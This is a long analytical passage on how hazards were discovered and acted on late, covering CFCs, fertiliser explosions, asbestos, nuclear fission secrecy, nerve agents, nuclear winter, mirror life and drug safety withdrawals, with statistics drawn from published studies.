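The United States banned CFCs in aerosols in 1977, several years before most of Europe acted, according to the *Introduction* to the European Environment Agency's first collection of hazard histories. In 1985 Joe Farman and two colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported a severe seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica. The 1974 theory had not predicted such a hole. A NASA satellite had also recorded low values, but the data processing had flagged them as suspect. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, while scientists were still establishing the cause of the hole. In March 1988 an international panel confirmed global ozone losses and attributed the hole mainly to chlorine from CFCs and related gases.

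CFCs had the longest discovery lag of the four and the shortest protection lag. The protection lag was probably shorter because only a few companies made CFCs and they could develop replacements.

### Explosions of stored fertiliser

Ammonium nitrate, a nitrogen fertiliser, was known to be explosive by 1921 because armies had used it in munitions during the First World War. But the chemical company BASF believed that the fertiliser it stored at Oppau in Germany was safe to handle in bulk. Workers there had repeated one routine operation thousands of times without an accident. On 21 September 1921 the store exploded during that operation and killed more than 500 people. Two months earlier, an ammonium nitrate explosion at a railway station in Kriewald, Upper Silesia, had killed 19.

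On 16 April 1947 a ship loaded with ammonium nitrate fertiliser caught fire in the harbour of Texas City. It exploded after a crowd had gathered to watch the smoke, and a second ship exploded the next day. About 580 people died, including almost the entire volunteer fire brigade. The fertiliser came from a government programme to help feed Europe after the war. The US Supreme Court ruled in 1953 that the victims could not sue the government for negligence, and Congress voted them compensation in 1955.

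Safety rules for ammonium nitrate changed piece by piece. US port rules came to require a permit to load some grades, and loading had to take place far from populated areas. Federal workplace rules on storage followed in 1971. After an explosion in Toulouse killed about 30 people in 2001, the European Union lowered the quantities at which a site must follow its major-accident rules. But a fertiliser store in West, Texas, exploded in 2013 and killed 15 people. In 2020, ammonium nitrate stored in the port of Beirut exploded and killed more than 200, after officials had warned about it in writing for years.

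The discovery lag for fertiliser was about two years, and the protection lag has not ended everywhere. The knowledge gained at Oppau in 1921 did not protect the dockers and firefighters of Texas City 26 years later.

### Not known, or known and not acted on

The harm from CFCs was unknown for 43 of the 65 years between their first wide use and their phase-out in rich countries, or about two-thirds of the time. For asbestos in Britain, the share of the equivalent period is between 16 and 43 per cent, depending on whether the harm is counted as known from the 1898 warning or the 1930 survey. For leaded petrol, it is close to zero. Earlier discovery could have helped most with CFCs. A second discoverer of the harm from leaded petrol in 1923 would have made little difference, because the industry and the government overruled the people who warned about it.

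Much of the delay over asbestos came after people suspected harm but did not investigate it. Murray told the 1906 inquiry that the disease had become less likely because factories were taking more care over dust. Gee and Greenberg call the flaw in this reasoning the "latency lacuna". Asbestos diseases take 10 to 40 years to appear, so the cases seen in any given year reflect only the conditions of decades earlier. An employer can always reply that conditions have improved since then, and nobody can refute this until another few decades have passed. Researchers used a version of the same argument at a conference in New York in 1964.

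The health of some old workers was similarly misleading. In the 1980s, staff at British asbestos plants told Gee, then a union safety adviser, about retired colleagues who still came to the annual pensioners' party. These examples left out the workers whom asbestos had killed. Deane had described the same error in 1898.

Asbestos stayed in use after its danger was plain largely for financial reasons. Substitutes existed for most uses by the 1970s, and some American refineries had used mineral wool since the 1940s. But asbestos was cheap because its price left out the cost of the illness it caused, and industry cartels worked to slow the spread of substitutes. The Netherlands banned asbestos in 1993. Gee and Greenberg cite a Dutch estimate that a ban in 1965, when experts had widely accepted the evidence linking asbestos to mesothelioma, would have spared about 34,000 of the country's 52,600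 victims.

### How the European Environment Agency chose its cases

The best-known collection of such histories is the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001) and its second volume (2013). The first volume's 14 case studies include asbestos and CFCs, and the second volume covers leaded petrol. Neither has a chapter on fertiliser explosions.

For the first volume, the editors chose well-known hazards whose effects scientists understood well enough that governments' responses could be judged. They asked each author when the first credible warning came, what the authorities did or failed to do, what the consequences were, and what lessons followed. The European Environment Agency acknowledges that most of the authors had taken part in the events. Farman wrote the chapter on the ozone layer, and Greenberg had helped to set up the first register of mesothelioma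 cases.

All 14 cases are what the agency calls "false negatives", hazards that governments treated as harmless. The editors invited industry representatives to submit cases of the opposite kind, in which precautions had proved unnecessary. The representatives pointed to an American publication with some 25 examples but declined to submit the strongest half-dozen.

According to the European Environment Agency's *Introduction* (2013) to the second volume, the editors chose its topics with an advisory board, members of the agency's scientific committee and the Collegium Ramazzini, an academy of environmental health specialists. Irving Selikoff, whose studies helped establish the dangers of asbestos, was one of the academy's founders. The agency again sought authors who had been substantially involved in their subjects, and experts in each field reviewed the chapters. The volume also covers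 newer technologies, such as mobile phones and nanotechnology, whose harm was still in question.

An obvious criticism is that collecting only hazards that authorities missed will lead editors to conclude that authorities generally miss hazards. Authors who were involved in a case know the documents better than anyone, but they may also judge an early warning to be clearer than it looked at the time, a criticism Bartrip makes about asbestos. The individual histories are still good evidence of how a danger stayed hidden, who noticed it and what happened to the warning, but they don't show how often widely used materials turn out to be dangerous. They are also a weak basis for general rules about delay, since the European Environment Agency itself concluded in 2013 that every case had unique characteristics.

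### A study of alleged false alarms

In *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*, Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007) searched the literature and interviewed experts to find cases that someone had described as needless regulation. They found 88, including damage to the ozone layer and asbestos in schools.

To count as a real false alarm, a case had to meet two conditions. The authorities must have suspected a risk and imposed measures against it, and later evidence must have shown with at least "high confidence", a probability of 67 per cent or more, that the suspected risk did not exist. Only four cases qualified. Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, list how the study classified all 88:

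| Category | Cases |
|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 |
| The evidence was still undecided | 32 |
| Nobody regulated the alleged risk | 11 |
| Critics had defined the risk too narrowly | 7 |
| Reducing one risk would have raised another | 6 |
| Real false alarm | 4 |

The four false alarms were a US requirement for warning labels on the sweetener saccharin, official reluctance to allow food irradiation, extra maize planting in 1971 against a crop disease that did little damage that year, and the American swine flu vaccination programme of 1976. The programme began after twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill with a new strain of influenza and one of them died. The government aimed to vaccinate the whole population and reached about 40 million people, but the epidemic never came. By mid-December, doctors had reported 107 cases of a rare neurological disease, six of them fatal.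 The disease was more common among the vaccinated, so acting on a false alarm can also kill people.

Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, welcomed the attempt to count false alarms but objected to the criteria. Cox argued that the study called many highly uncertain risks "real" although nobody had demonstrated harm, for example by treating deliberately cautious regulatory assumptions as true values and some ambiguous statistical associations as established causes. These criteria could hide many false alarms. The study's list gives this objection some support because it classifies the flavour enhancer monosodium glutamate as a real risk, although the US Food and Drug Administration considers it generally safe.

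The number of warnings counted as wrong depends as much on the definition as on the evidence. Hansen and colleagues were studying excessive regulation, so they reasonably excluded scares that led to no rules. An estimate of how often warnings prove wrong should include those scares, such as the claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism, which large studies have refuted.

Four of the 88 cases were false alarms, which is under 5 per cent. Excluding the undecided cases, the trade-offs and the narrowly defined risks raises the share to four in 43, or 9 per cent. If all 11 unregulated scares were also unfounded, the share would be 15 in 43, or 35 per cent. That is an upper limit for this set of cases, because some of the 11 scares were justified. The Dalkon Shield contraceptive device, for example, caused serious infections.

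Hansen and Tickner acknowledge that other researchers might classify the cases differently, but they still conclude that false alarms are "few and far between" compared with missed hazards. The study cannot support that comparison, because it sampled only alleged false alarms and did not count missed hazards. It is also not independent of the Late lessons volumes. Krayer von Krauss co-wrote a chapter of the first and Tickner reviewed for it, while the European Environment Agency's *Acknowledgements* list Hansen as an editor of the second. A fair comparison would need a list of warnings drawn up before anyone knew which would prove right.

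## Scientific findings that turned out to have destructive uses

Unlike asbestos or leaded petrol, a scientific finding harms nobody until someone acts on it, so people have to deduce the danger or discover it by accident in a laboratory.

### Nuclear fission

In 1934 Enrico Fermi's group in Rome began bombarding the elements with neutrons, which can enter an atomic nucleus easily because they carry no electric charge. Bombarding uranium, the heaviest element then known, produced several new kinds of radioactivity, and the group concluded that they had made even heavier elements. They had actually split uranium nuclei, but nobody realised this until December 1938.

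Pearson (2015), in *On the belated discovery of fission*, blames the delay in discovering fission mainly on physicists' unquestioned belief that a nucleus struck by a neutron could throw out nothing heavier than an alpha particle, a cluster of two protons and two neutrons. According to the theory behind this belief, an even split of uranium was 10^453 times less likely than the release of an alpha particle. Sime (2015), in *Lise Meitner and the discovery of fission*, replies that chemists also made a mistake. They expected elements beyond uranium to behave like those in a different part of the periodic table, and for four years leading radiochemists such as Otto Hahn were certain that they were observing elements beyond uranium.

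In September 1934 the chemist Ida Noddack correctly suggested that uranium might be breaking into large pieces, a possibility Fermi had not ruled out. Researchers in Rome, Berlin and Paris knew her article. Segrè, a member of Fermi's group, admits in *The Discovery of Nuclear Fission* that anyone who had grasped its importance could easily have discovered fission in 1935. He finds it equally astounding that Noddack did not try the experiment herself. She and her husband had wrongly claimed to have discovered an element, which may have made physicists less willing to listen to her.

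Fermi's group nearly saw direct evidence of fission. They covered a uranium sample with thin aluminium foil to block its natural radiation, but the foil also stopped the fission fragments. Segrè had heard that researchers in Zurich saw the large electrical pulses these fragments produce but blamed them on a faulty detector. He was not sure his own group would have understood the pulses either.

In December 1938, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann showed in Berlin that uranium bombarded with neutrons contained barium, an element a little over half as heavy. Their former colleague Lise Meitner, who had fled Germany that July, and her nephew Otto Frisch worked out over Christmas that the uranium nucleus had split. Pearson thinks the Second World War would almost certainly have taken a different form if the discovery had come even two years earlier, though he doesn't claim to know whether the result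 would have been better or worse.

### The attempt to keep fission secret

Leo Szilard had worried about nuclear explosives since 1933, when he thought of the chain reaction. According to Weart's *Scientists with a secret*, Szilard patented the idea, persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret, and in 1935 proposed that physicists in a few countries share dangerous results only with one another. Leading British physicists thought the reactions he had in mind would not work, and they were right. Szilard eventually gave up. In his reminiscences, in *The Intellectual Migration*, he describes writing to the Admiralty to withdraw the patent, in a letter dated 21 December 1938, the day before Hahn and Strassmann submitted their evidence of uranium fission.

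When Szilard heard about fission in January 1939, he saw that it might supply what his scheme had lacked, and he wanted any further results kept from Germany. Fermi, by then in New York, answered "Nuts!" Asked why, he said that a chain reaction was only a remote possibility, perhaps 10 per cent. The physicist Isidor Rabi replied that 10 per cent is not remote "if it means that we may die of it". Szilard later wrote that he and Fermi had both wanted to be conservative, but Fermi took this to mean playing down the possibility, while he took it to mean assuming the worst and taking precautions.

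By March 1939, groups in New York and Paris had each found that fission releases neutrons, which a chain reaction needs. Szilard and his friends proposed that physicists still send papers to journals, to establish who had been first, but that the journals delay printing them. Laboratories in the United States, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange the results privately. Two prominent British physicists agreed to help, and Niels Bohr went along with the plan although he doubted it would work.

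Frédéric Joliot, who led the Paris group, refused. He believed in open science, and he and his colleagues feared that rivals would publish first, making it harder for the Paris group to raise money for nuclear power. They also expected private copies to reach Germany anyway. A mistaken American news release had led them to think the main result was already out. In New York, the head of the physics department then decided to publish as well. Szilard says this was partly because Rabi, on finding that a physicist in Illinois knew about the work, assumed it had leaked. In fact, Szilard had told the physicist in confidence.

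On 22 April 1939 the French group published its estimate of how many neutrons each fission released. Weart credits the paper with prompting scientists in Britain and Germany to alert their governments, which then began to support research. Physicists in the warring countries stopped publishing on fission that autumn. In the United States, Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, persuaded journal editors in June 1940 to send him fission papers before printing them. A committee of physicists then decided which to hold back, without government involvement.

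Secrecy seems to have mattered even this late. Earlier in 1940, Fermi had reluctantly agreed not to publish a measurement showing that carbon would work in a reactor. German scientists got the same measurement wrong and committed to a much scarcer material. Weart thinks publishing Fermi's result might conceivably have changed the course of the war.

The official American account, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, attributes the early efforts at secrecy largely to a small group of foreign-born physicists, because their American-born colleagues were not used to thinking of their science in military terms. It includes Fermi in the group, although he was unreceptive to the idea. *Nuclear Fission* (1986), a study of reactions to the discovery in 1939, found that the public commonly knew a bomb was possible, but that few people thought hard about what it would mean for morality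 or international relations.

The United States destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945, just over six and a half years after Hahn and Strassmann's paper appeared. The discovery lag was nearly five years if counted from Fermi's first uranium paper in 1934, but only a few weeks if counted from the publication of fission. The physicists who then argued about secrecy mostly agreed on the physics but disagreed about how to act on a danger that might not be real.

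### How far public knowledge could take an outsider

Between 1964 and 1967, the American weapons laboratory at Livermore tested how much protection secrecy still gave against the spread of nuclear weapons. In the Nth Country Experiment, named after whichever country might next acquire them, the laboratory asked three young physicists to design a nuclear bomb. They had recent doctorates, no weapons experience and no access to classified information. One left early. The group spent about three person-years on the work over roughly two and a half years, and the laboratory judged the design credible.

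The result applies only to designing a bomb. The physicists never had to build the device or obtain fissile uranium or plutonium. When they wanted to know how a test would turn out, weapons experts told them. They were also capable and had salaries, computers and a good library. Still, if two or three beginners could manage the design in the 1960s, secrecy about design was already a weak barrier.

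Nielsen identifies fissile material as the bottleneck to building nuclear weapons and thinks the nuclear states still control it fairly well. He also recounts that Ted Taylor, a leading American weapons designer, told the writer John McPhee that there was a very simple way to make a bomb, but refused to describe it. McPhee published the remark in a book, which spurred at least two people to produce plausible designs. Learning that something is possible can therefore help people even without the details, because they then know the search is worth their time.

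Governments can guard a few kinds of rare material much more easily than they can guard an idea. That protection is missing in Bostrom's "easy nukes" story, where a bomb needs no rare material.

### Nerve agents

Gerhard Schrader, a chemist at the German company I. G. Farben, was looking for new insecticides and hoped to help relieve world hunger, according to the profile *Gerhard Schrader*. On 23 December 1936 he discovered the compound later called tabun. *Organophosphate Chemical Nerve Agents, Oxidative Stress, and NADPH Oxidase Inhibitors*, a medical review, reports that a spilled drop gave him a headache, narrowed his pupils and restricted his breathing. A 1935 German ordinance required the company to report the finding to the military. Two years after the discovery of tabun, Schrader's team found sarin, which is more toxic.

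Schrader recognised the hazard almost immediately, but the knowledge went to the institution most likely to turn it into a weapon. Germany produced at least 12,000 tons of tabun during the war, according to *Simple Chemical and Cholinesterase Methods for the Detection of Nerve Agents*, but never used nerve agents in battle. Lockwood, who has written a history of insects as weapons, thinks this was probably because German leaders believed the Allies could retaliate with nerve agents of their own. The Allies had none, and learned of the German stocks only as they overran them in 1945.

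Similar findings came before and after this discovery. In 1932 two chemists in Berlin reported that the vapour of related compounds affected their own breathing and sight. In the 1950s research on pesticides and medicines in Britain, Sweden and Germany led to a second family of nerve agents. By then chemists knew what this class of compounds could do. The second family is therefore better evidence that civilian research can keep producing weapons than that the danger was still hidden.

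The Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans nerve agents and other chemical weapons, came into force in 1997. If the treaty counts as the remedy, the protection lag was about 60 years, although some governments have used nerve agents since. Small groups can use them too. In 1995, Aum Shinrikyo released sarin on the Tokyo underground and killed more than a dozen people. The group had trained chemists and plenty of money, but it killed far fewer people than it had hoped.

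### The mousepox experiment

In the late 1990s, a group in Canberra that included Ronald Jackson and Ian Ramshaw was trying to control the mouse plagues that regularly damage Australian crops, using a virus that would make mice infertile. The researchers altered the mousepox virus, which does not infect people. The altered virus unexpectedly killed mice that were naturally resistant to mousepox and some that the researchers had vaccinated.

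People worried about what the result might imply for related viruses that do infect humans. The researchers consulted officials before publishing the work in early 2001, and said they wanted to alert others to the danger. Critics thought the paper revealed too much. The paper has since been a standard example in arguments about dual-use biology.

Later in 2001 two other Canberra scientists, Arno Müllbacher and Mario Lobigs, argued that the outcome could have been predicted from earlier published work. If they were right, keeping the paper secret would have given less protection than its critics supposed, because a careful reader of the earlier work could have found the danger without the experiment. But nobody had publicly predicted the outcome before the mice died. The experiment also showed a hazard only in mice, and nobody is known to have used the finding to harm people.

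### Nuclear winter

Nuclear weapons had existed for 37 years before scientists noticed that using many of them might severely cool the planet. Earlier studies of how nuclear war would affect the atmosphere had concentrated on the ozone layer. In 1982 the journal *Ambio* published a paper it had commissioned on the subject from two atmospheric chemists, Paul Crutzen and John Birks. They calculated that smoke from burning forests, cities and oil could block much of the sunlight over the northern hemisphere for weeks.

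In 1983 Richard Turco, Carl Sagan and three colleagues estimated how smoke from cities burning in a nuclear war would affect temperature, and called the result "nuclear winter". Some of them had studied how dust storms cool the surface of Mars. It was already well known that bombing had caused enormous firestorms in Hamburg and Hiroshima, but a long 1975 report by the US National Academy of Sciences on the worldwide effects of nuclear war considered mainly dust, fallout and ozone.

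Much of the delay seems to have come from the split between military planning and climate science. Military planners concentrated on blast and radiation and often left fire out of their damage estimates because it was hard to predict, while few climate scientists worked on war. Computer climate models were also primitive before the 1970s, so an earlier warning would have been much less precise. Large thermonuclear arsenals date only from the late 1950s, and counting from then cuts the lag to about 25 years.

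Scientists still dispute how severe a nuclear winter would be. By 1986, better models showed much milder cooling than the first estimates. Sagan warned in 1991 that smoke from burning Kuwaiti oil wells might disrupt farming in South Asia, but the smoke did not rise high enough to do so. From 2007, Alan Robock and colleagues again found severe and long-lasting cooling, even after a regional war. A Los Alamos study in 2018 found a much smaller effect for a similar war. The results depend mainly on how much would burn and how high the soot would rise, and nobody can test either at full scale.

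### Mirror life

Many biological molecules could exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands, but life mostly uses only one form of each. A mirror bacterium would be made of the opposite forms. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that creating such organisms would pose a great risk to human health and ecosystems, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Weigh the Risks of ‘Mirror Life’*. Scientific American's *Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn* reports that the group included Nobel Prize winners and that a long technical report accompanied the *Science* article.

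The main fear is that mirror bacteria might evade the immune systems of people, animals and plants. Kate Adamala, the first author of the *Science* article, had been working towards a mirror cell and gave up the project. A magazine article had discussed the dangers of mirror cells in 2010, but the 2024 group examined them in detail and included people who would otherwise have been trying to build a mirror cell.

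Mirror life was still hypothetical in 2026. BBC Science Focus reported in July that technical obstacles still made a mirror cell impossible. But it quoted the United Nations' scientific advisory board, which had concluded in March that the ability to develop mirror life was growing and that further progress could allow a wider range of people to attempt it. An article by Think Global Health puts the likely date for creating mirror life in the coming decades. Its authors knew of no scientist who still had that long-term goal, and believed that all research aimed at mirror bacteria had stopped.

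The debate in 2026 is mostly about how much other research to restrict. Mirror-image proteins may make useful medicines because the body breaks them down slowly, and writers in Think Global Health want research on them to continue. Some of the same techniques could also help scientists build a mirror cell. *Mirror Life*, a commentary on the dispute, cites a 2025 *Nature* article in which Ting Zhu, who works on mirror-image molecules, asked whether research on mirror-image molecular biology should stop at all. *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?* (Cara, 2026) describes scientists campaigning for a ban or at least heavy restrictions.

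Some researchers have moved on to defences against mirror life and to how to communicate its risks, as in *Principles for Communicating the Risks of Mirror Life* (Parker, Crawford and colleagues, 2026). In November, Nield (2026) reported in *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity* that scientists may now have a way to detect mirror organisms.

Nobody can confirm the hazard directly without making the organism, which the warning is meant to prevent. For now, the evidence comes from what biologists know about immunity and from experiments with individual mirror molecules. That is enough to justify not making mirror bacteria, since few people see much benefit in them. It is weaker support for stopping work on mirror-image medicines, which have more concrete benefits and pose a more remote danger.

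### Fears that did not hold up

Edward Teller's worry in 1942 that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere is the best-known false alarm of this kind. He re-examined it with Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin in a Los Alamos report of August 1946, a year after the first nuclear test. For ignition to spread, nitrogen fusion would have to release energy faster than the hot gas radiated it away. They chose assumptions that favoured ignition and still found that the losses were always greater, though by less than a factor of two at the closest point. They concluded that ignition was unlikely but recommended further work because the argument was complicated and the experimental data were poor.

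The reasoning held up, and much larger explosions in the decades since have not ignited the air. But the episode is less reassuring than it sounds, because the test went ahead based on earlier calculations and the full written analysis came afterward.

Other feared disasters also did not happen. In the 1960s Soviet chemists reported an unusually thick form of water, later called polywater. In 1969 an American scientist, F. J. Donahoe, warned in *Nature* that it might spread by converting ordinary water into more polywater, and called it the most dangerous material on Earth. By 1973 chemists had shown that polywater was ordinary water with impurities. Before a particle collider opened on Long Island in 2000, a panel of physicists considered whether it could create a particle or a black hole that would destroy the planet. They pointed out that cosmic rays have been causing comparable collisions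 for billions of years, and the collider has since run without incident.

Experiments showed that polywater did not exist, while the case for the collider's safety rested largely on evidence from nature. The physicists of 1942 had neither kind of evidence and had to rely on calculation. Biologists assessing mirror life are in the most similar position, because no natural mirror organism is known, though they can take much longer to study the question than a wartime weapons programme could.

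### Who found the hazards, and when

| Case | Who recognised the danger | Were they looking for it? | Did the warning precede the capability? | Was the danger real? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb | Szilard and other physicists, 1939 | Szilard was; the discoverers of fission were not | Yes, by about six years | Yes |
| Nerve agents | An industrial chemist, 1936 | No | No | Yes |
| Altered mousepox | Pest-control researchers, by 2001 | No | No | In mice |
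| Nuclear winter | Atmospheric chemists, 1982 | They were studying the effects of nuclear war, but expected a different one | No, it came 37 years after the first bombs | Probably, but the severity is disputed |
| Mirror life | Biologists and others, 2024 | Yes | Yes | Unknown |
| Ignition of the atmosphere | Teller, 1942 | Yes | Yes, by about three years | No |
| Polywater | Donahoe, 1969 | Yes | Yes | No |

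Schrader and the Canberra group had already made something dangerous when they recognised the danger, so there was no time to prepare. The warnings that came before the capability were all based on reasoning about something that nobody had yet built or shown to exist. Such warnings are the most useful kind, but of the four in this table, one proved right, two proved wrong and one is still open. These are famous cases, so the proportions are weak evidence of how often advance warnings prove right in general.

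Checking the false alarms took little effort compared with the harm that ignoring a real danger could cause. A handful of theorists worked out whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere, and chemists disproved polywater within a few years as part of their ordinary work. The risk from mirror life may be harder to settle, because the decisive experiment is the one that people want to avoid.

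For all four dangers that the table marks as real or probably real, clues were in print before anyone recognised the danger. Noddack had published her suggestion, the Berlin chemists had described their symptoms, and the destruction of Hamburg was public knowledge. Clues to the mousepox result had also been published, if Müllbacher and Lobigs were right. A searcher who could read everything and combine ideas from distant fields might have found some of these dangers years earlier, but would also have found many plausible ideas that were wrong. Szilard spent five years looking for an element that would sustain a chain reaction, and he had not yet reached uranium when fission was discovered.

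## Medicines found harmful after approval

Researchers can use the records of medicines to calculate how often hazards are discovered late, which they cannot do with the histories of asbestos and fission. In most countries, a regulator must approve a new drug before a company may sell it, and the regulator records the date of approval. The denominator is the number of approved drugs in this register, including those that never caused trouble. Once a drug is on sale, doctors, patients and manufacturers report suspected harms, and the regulator announces serious warnings and withdrawals.

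Serious harms emerge after approval mainly because the trials are small and short. Most trials for approval by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) involve fewer than 1,000 patients and last six months or less, according to Fortune (2017). Suppose a drug causes liver failure in one patient in 10,000. A trial in which 1,000 people take it has only about a 10 per cent chance of including at least one case, and the doctors might well blame that case on something else. The trial would need about 30,000 patients to have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one case. If a million people take the drug after approval, about 100 will suffer liver failure.

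### How often serious harms emerge

In *Timing of New Black Box Warnings and Withdrawals for Prescription Medications*, Lasser, Allen and colleagues (2002) followed the 548 new drugs that the FDA approved from 1975 to 1999. They searched 26 annual volumes of a standard collection of drug labels for safety withdrawals and for boxed warnings added after approval. The FDA can require a boxed warning for problems that may lead to death or serious injury. By 2000, 45 drugs had gained a boxed warning and 16 had been withdrawn, including five that had gained a warning first. In total, 56 of the 548 drugs (10.2 per cent) had gained a warning, been withdrawn, or both.

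Many of the 548 drugs were too new for slow harms to have appeared. After allowing for this, Lasser and colleagues estimated that a new drug had a 20 per cent chance of a boxed warning or withdrawal within 25 years, and a 4 per cent chance of withdrawal alone. Half of the withdrawals came within two years of launch. Some warnings took far longer. Pemoline, a stimulant, gained a boxed warning about liver damage almost 23 years after approval.

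Lasser and other researchers later extended the count to 748 drugs that the FDA approved up to 2009. The Hospitalist reports that 15.2 per cent gained a boxed warning and 4.3 per cent left the market for safety reasons. The study, *Era of faster FDA drug approval has also seen increased black-box warnings* (2014), compared drugs approved before and after a 1992 law meant to speed up FDA reviews. The rate of new boxed warnings and withdrawals rose from 21.2 per 100 drugs approved before the law to 26.7 per 100 approved after it. Faster reviews may have missed more harms, but closer monitoring of drugs already on sale could also produce such a rise.

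*Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (Downing, Shah and colleagues, 2017) covers the 222 new medicines that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010. It counts withdrawals, boxed warnings and safety communications (public notices about a newly identified risk). By February 2017, 71 of the medicines, or 32 per cent, had had at least one such event, and the median time from approval to the first event was 4.2 years. Only three of the 123 events were withdrawals.

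Safety events were about twice as frequent among medicines that the FDA approved close to its decision deadline. But medicines reviewed in under 200 days had less than half as many events as the rest. Review speed alone therefore does not explain the events well, perhaps because the FDA approves the clearest cases quickly.

The main recent follow-up, *Postmarket Drug Safety−Related Actions* (Doernberg, Wallach and colleagues, 2026), covers 560 medicines approved from 2001 to 2019 and runs to the end of 2024. The FDA took at least one safety action on 130 of them, or 23.2 per cent. The researchers examined whether a 2007 law that gave the FDA more power to demand safety studies and label changes had made a difference. Among medicines approved before the law took effect, 20.7 per cent had a safety action within five years, compared with 14.4 per cent of those approved afterwards, a difference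 that could be due to chance. But among medicines that did have an action within five years, the median time to it fell from 3.1 years to 1.8.

Among the more recent approvals, medicines for rare diseases went roughly eight times as long as other medicines before a first safety action, although the margin of error is wide. The researchers attribute this to the small number of patients, according to AJMC's *Postmarket Drug Safety Timelines Largely Unchanged After FDA Amendments Act*. This fits the general pattern for accidental harm, in which wider use produces more evidence.

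### Why the rates differ

Most of the disagreement between these rates comes from what each study counted. *Correlates of Labeling Changes and Serious Safety Outcomes for New Molecular Entities* (Pinnow, 2016) shows this with a single set of 278 drugs. Of these, 202 (73 per cent) had some safety-related label change or a withdrawal, 35 (13 per cent) had a serious warning or a withdrawal, and one (0.4 per cent) was withdrawn. The published version, *Postmarket Safety Outcomes for New Molecular Entity (NME) Drugs* (Pinnow, Amr and colleagues, 2018), gives 70 per cent for the broadest measure.

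| Study | Drugs and years of approval | Event counted | Follow-up | Share affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lasser and colleagues | 548, 1975–1999 | New boxed warning or withdrawal | To 2000 | 10.2% observed; 20% estimated over 25 years |
| Downing and colleagues | 222, 2001–2010 | New boxed warning, withdrawal or safety communication | Median 11.7 years | 32.0% |
| Doernberg and colleagues | 560, 2001–2019 | New boxed warning, withdrawal or safety communication | Median 12.1 years | 23.2% |
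| Pinnow and colleagues | 278, 2002–2014 | Any safety change to the label, or withdrawal | Up to 13 years | 70.1% |

The gap between 32.0 and 23.2 per cent is harder to explain because both studies counted the same kinds of event and had nearly equal median follow-up. The later study includes some medicines with only five years on the market, and its newer medicines had fewer early actions.

*Black Box Warnings and Drug Safety* objects to counting only withdrawals because they are rare and depend on more than a drug's safety, although doing so would avoid arguments about which warnings are serious. *US postmarketed drug removals* (Bindel and Seifert, 2026) lists 166 drugs removed from the American market since 1955, of which manufacturers discontinued 88, often for commercial reasons. The maker of the anaesthetic thiopental stopped selling it because American prisons were using it in executions.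 In Canada, *How safe are new drugs?* counted 22 withdrawals among 528 new substances approved from 1990 to 2009, or 4.2 per cent, 19 of them for a specific safety problem.

The dates are also less exact than they look. Lasser and colleagues' list of individual drugs includes six blood-pressure medicines of one class that all gained a boxed warning about pregnancy in the same annual volume. Their delays since approval range from 1.5 to 11.7 years, although this was essentially one discovery counted six times. In other cases, a warning could take years to spread between similar drugs. One beta-blocker, a type of heart medicine, gained a warning about stopping treatment suddenly in 1983, a second gained it in 1985 and a third in 1987. Anyone who had compared the labels in 1983 could have asked whether the other two needed it.

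Some of these harms were known before approval. The makers of alosetron, a bowel medicine, had seen a dangerous inflammation of the colon in trials before the FDA approved it in February 2000, and the drug left the market that November. Such cases are not latent hazards, so the published rates, which include them, somewhat overstate how often a serious harm went entirely unrecognised until after approval.

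### From the first report to withdrawal

In *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions* (2016), Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson searched regulators' websites, World Health Organization lists and reference books for medicines withdrawn in any country because of suspected harm, then looked for the first published report of that harm. The study starts from withdrawals, so it cannot give the rate at which approved medicines are found harmful, but it separates the time taken to notice a harm from the time taken to act on it.

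| Median interval | All 462 products | Launched after 1960 |
|---|---|---|
| Launch to first report of harm | 8 years | 4 years |
| First report to first withdrawal | 6 years | 3 years |
| Launch to first withdrawal | 18 years | 10 years |

Reports of harm came sooner for more recently launched drugs. Part of this improvement is an artefact, because a drug launched in 2000 could appear in a list ending in 2013 only if its harm surfaced within 13 years. The interval between the first report and withdrawal did not shrink consistently for drugs launched after 1960, although from 1985 over 80 per cent of withdrawals came within five years of the first report, compared with just over half across the whole period. Drugs whose harms were reported quickly were not withdrawn any faster afterwards, which is good evidence that earlier discovery does not by itself bring an earlier remedy. Onakpoya and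 colleagues suggest that the remaining delay reflects inconsistent enforcement and the difficulty of proving that a drug caused the harm.

These intervals understate the delay in protecting patients, because they stop at the first withdrawal in any country. Only 43 of the 462 products left the market worldwide, and 179 left it in just one country, though some of those countries may have overreacted. European countries withdrew 309 of the products, and African countries withdrew 63. Onakpoya and colleagues conclude that harmful drugs are likely to stay on sale longer in Africa, where many regulators have little capacity to monitor them.

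### Who noticed the harm

For 71 per cent of the 462 products, the best evidence of harm before withdrawal was case reports, in which a treating doctor describes what happened to one or a few patients. That share fell from 85 per cent for drugs launched in the 1950s to 35 per cent for those launched from 2000 to 2008, though the last group contains only 26 drugs.

The best-known example is thalidomide, which the West German company Grünenthal began selling as a sedative in October 1957. Doctors also prescribed it for morning sickness. In November 1961 Widukind Lenz, a Hamburg paediatrician, told the company that he suspected it of causing severe limb defects in babies. William McBride, an Australian obstetrician, published a similar suspicion in December. Grünenthal withdrew the drug within two weeks of Lenz's warning, but sales in Japan continued until September 1962. Thalidomide injured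 about 10,000 children worldwide. The discovery lag was four years, and the protection lag ranged from less than two weeks in West Germany to about ten months in Japan.

Such limb defects are otherwise so rare that a doctor could become suspicious after a handful of cases. A drug that causes more of a common illness is much harder to catch this way. The painkiller rofecoxib went on sale in 1999 and raised the risk of heart attacks, which many of its older users would have had anyway. Its maker, Merck, withdrew it in 2004 after a randomised trial found more heart attacks among patients on the drug than among similar patients on a placebo.

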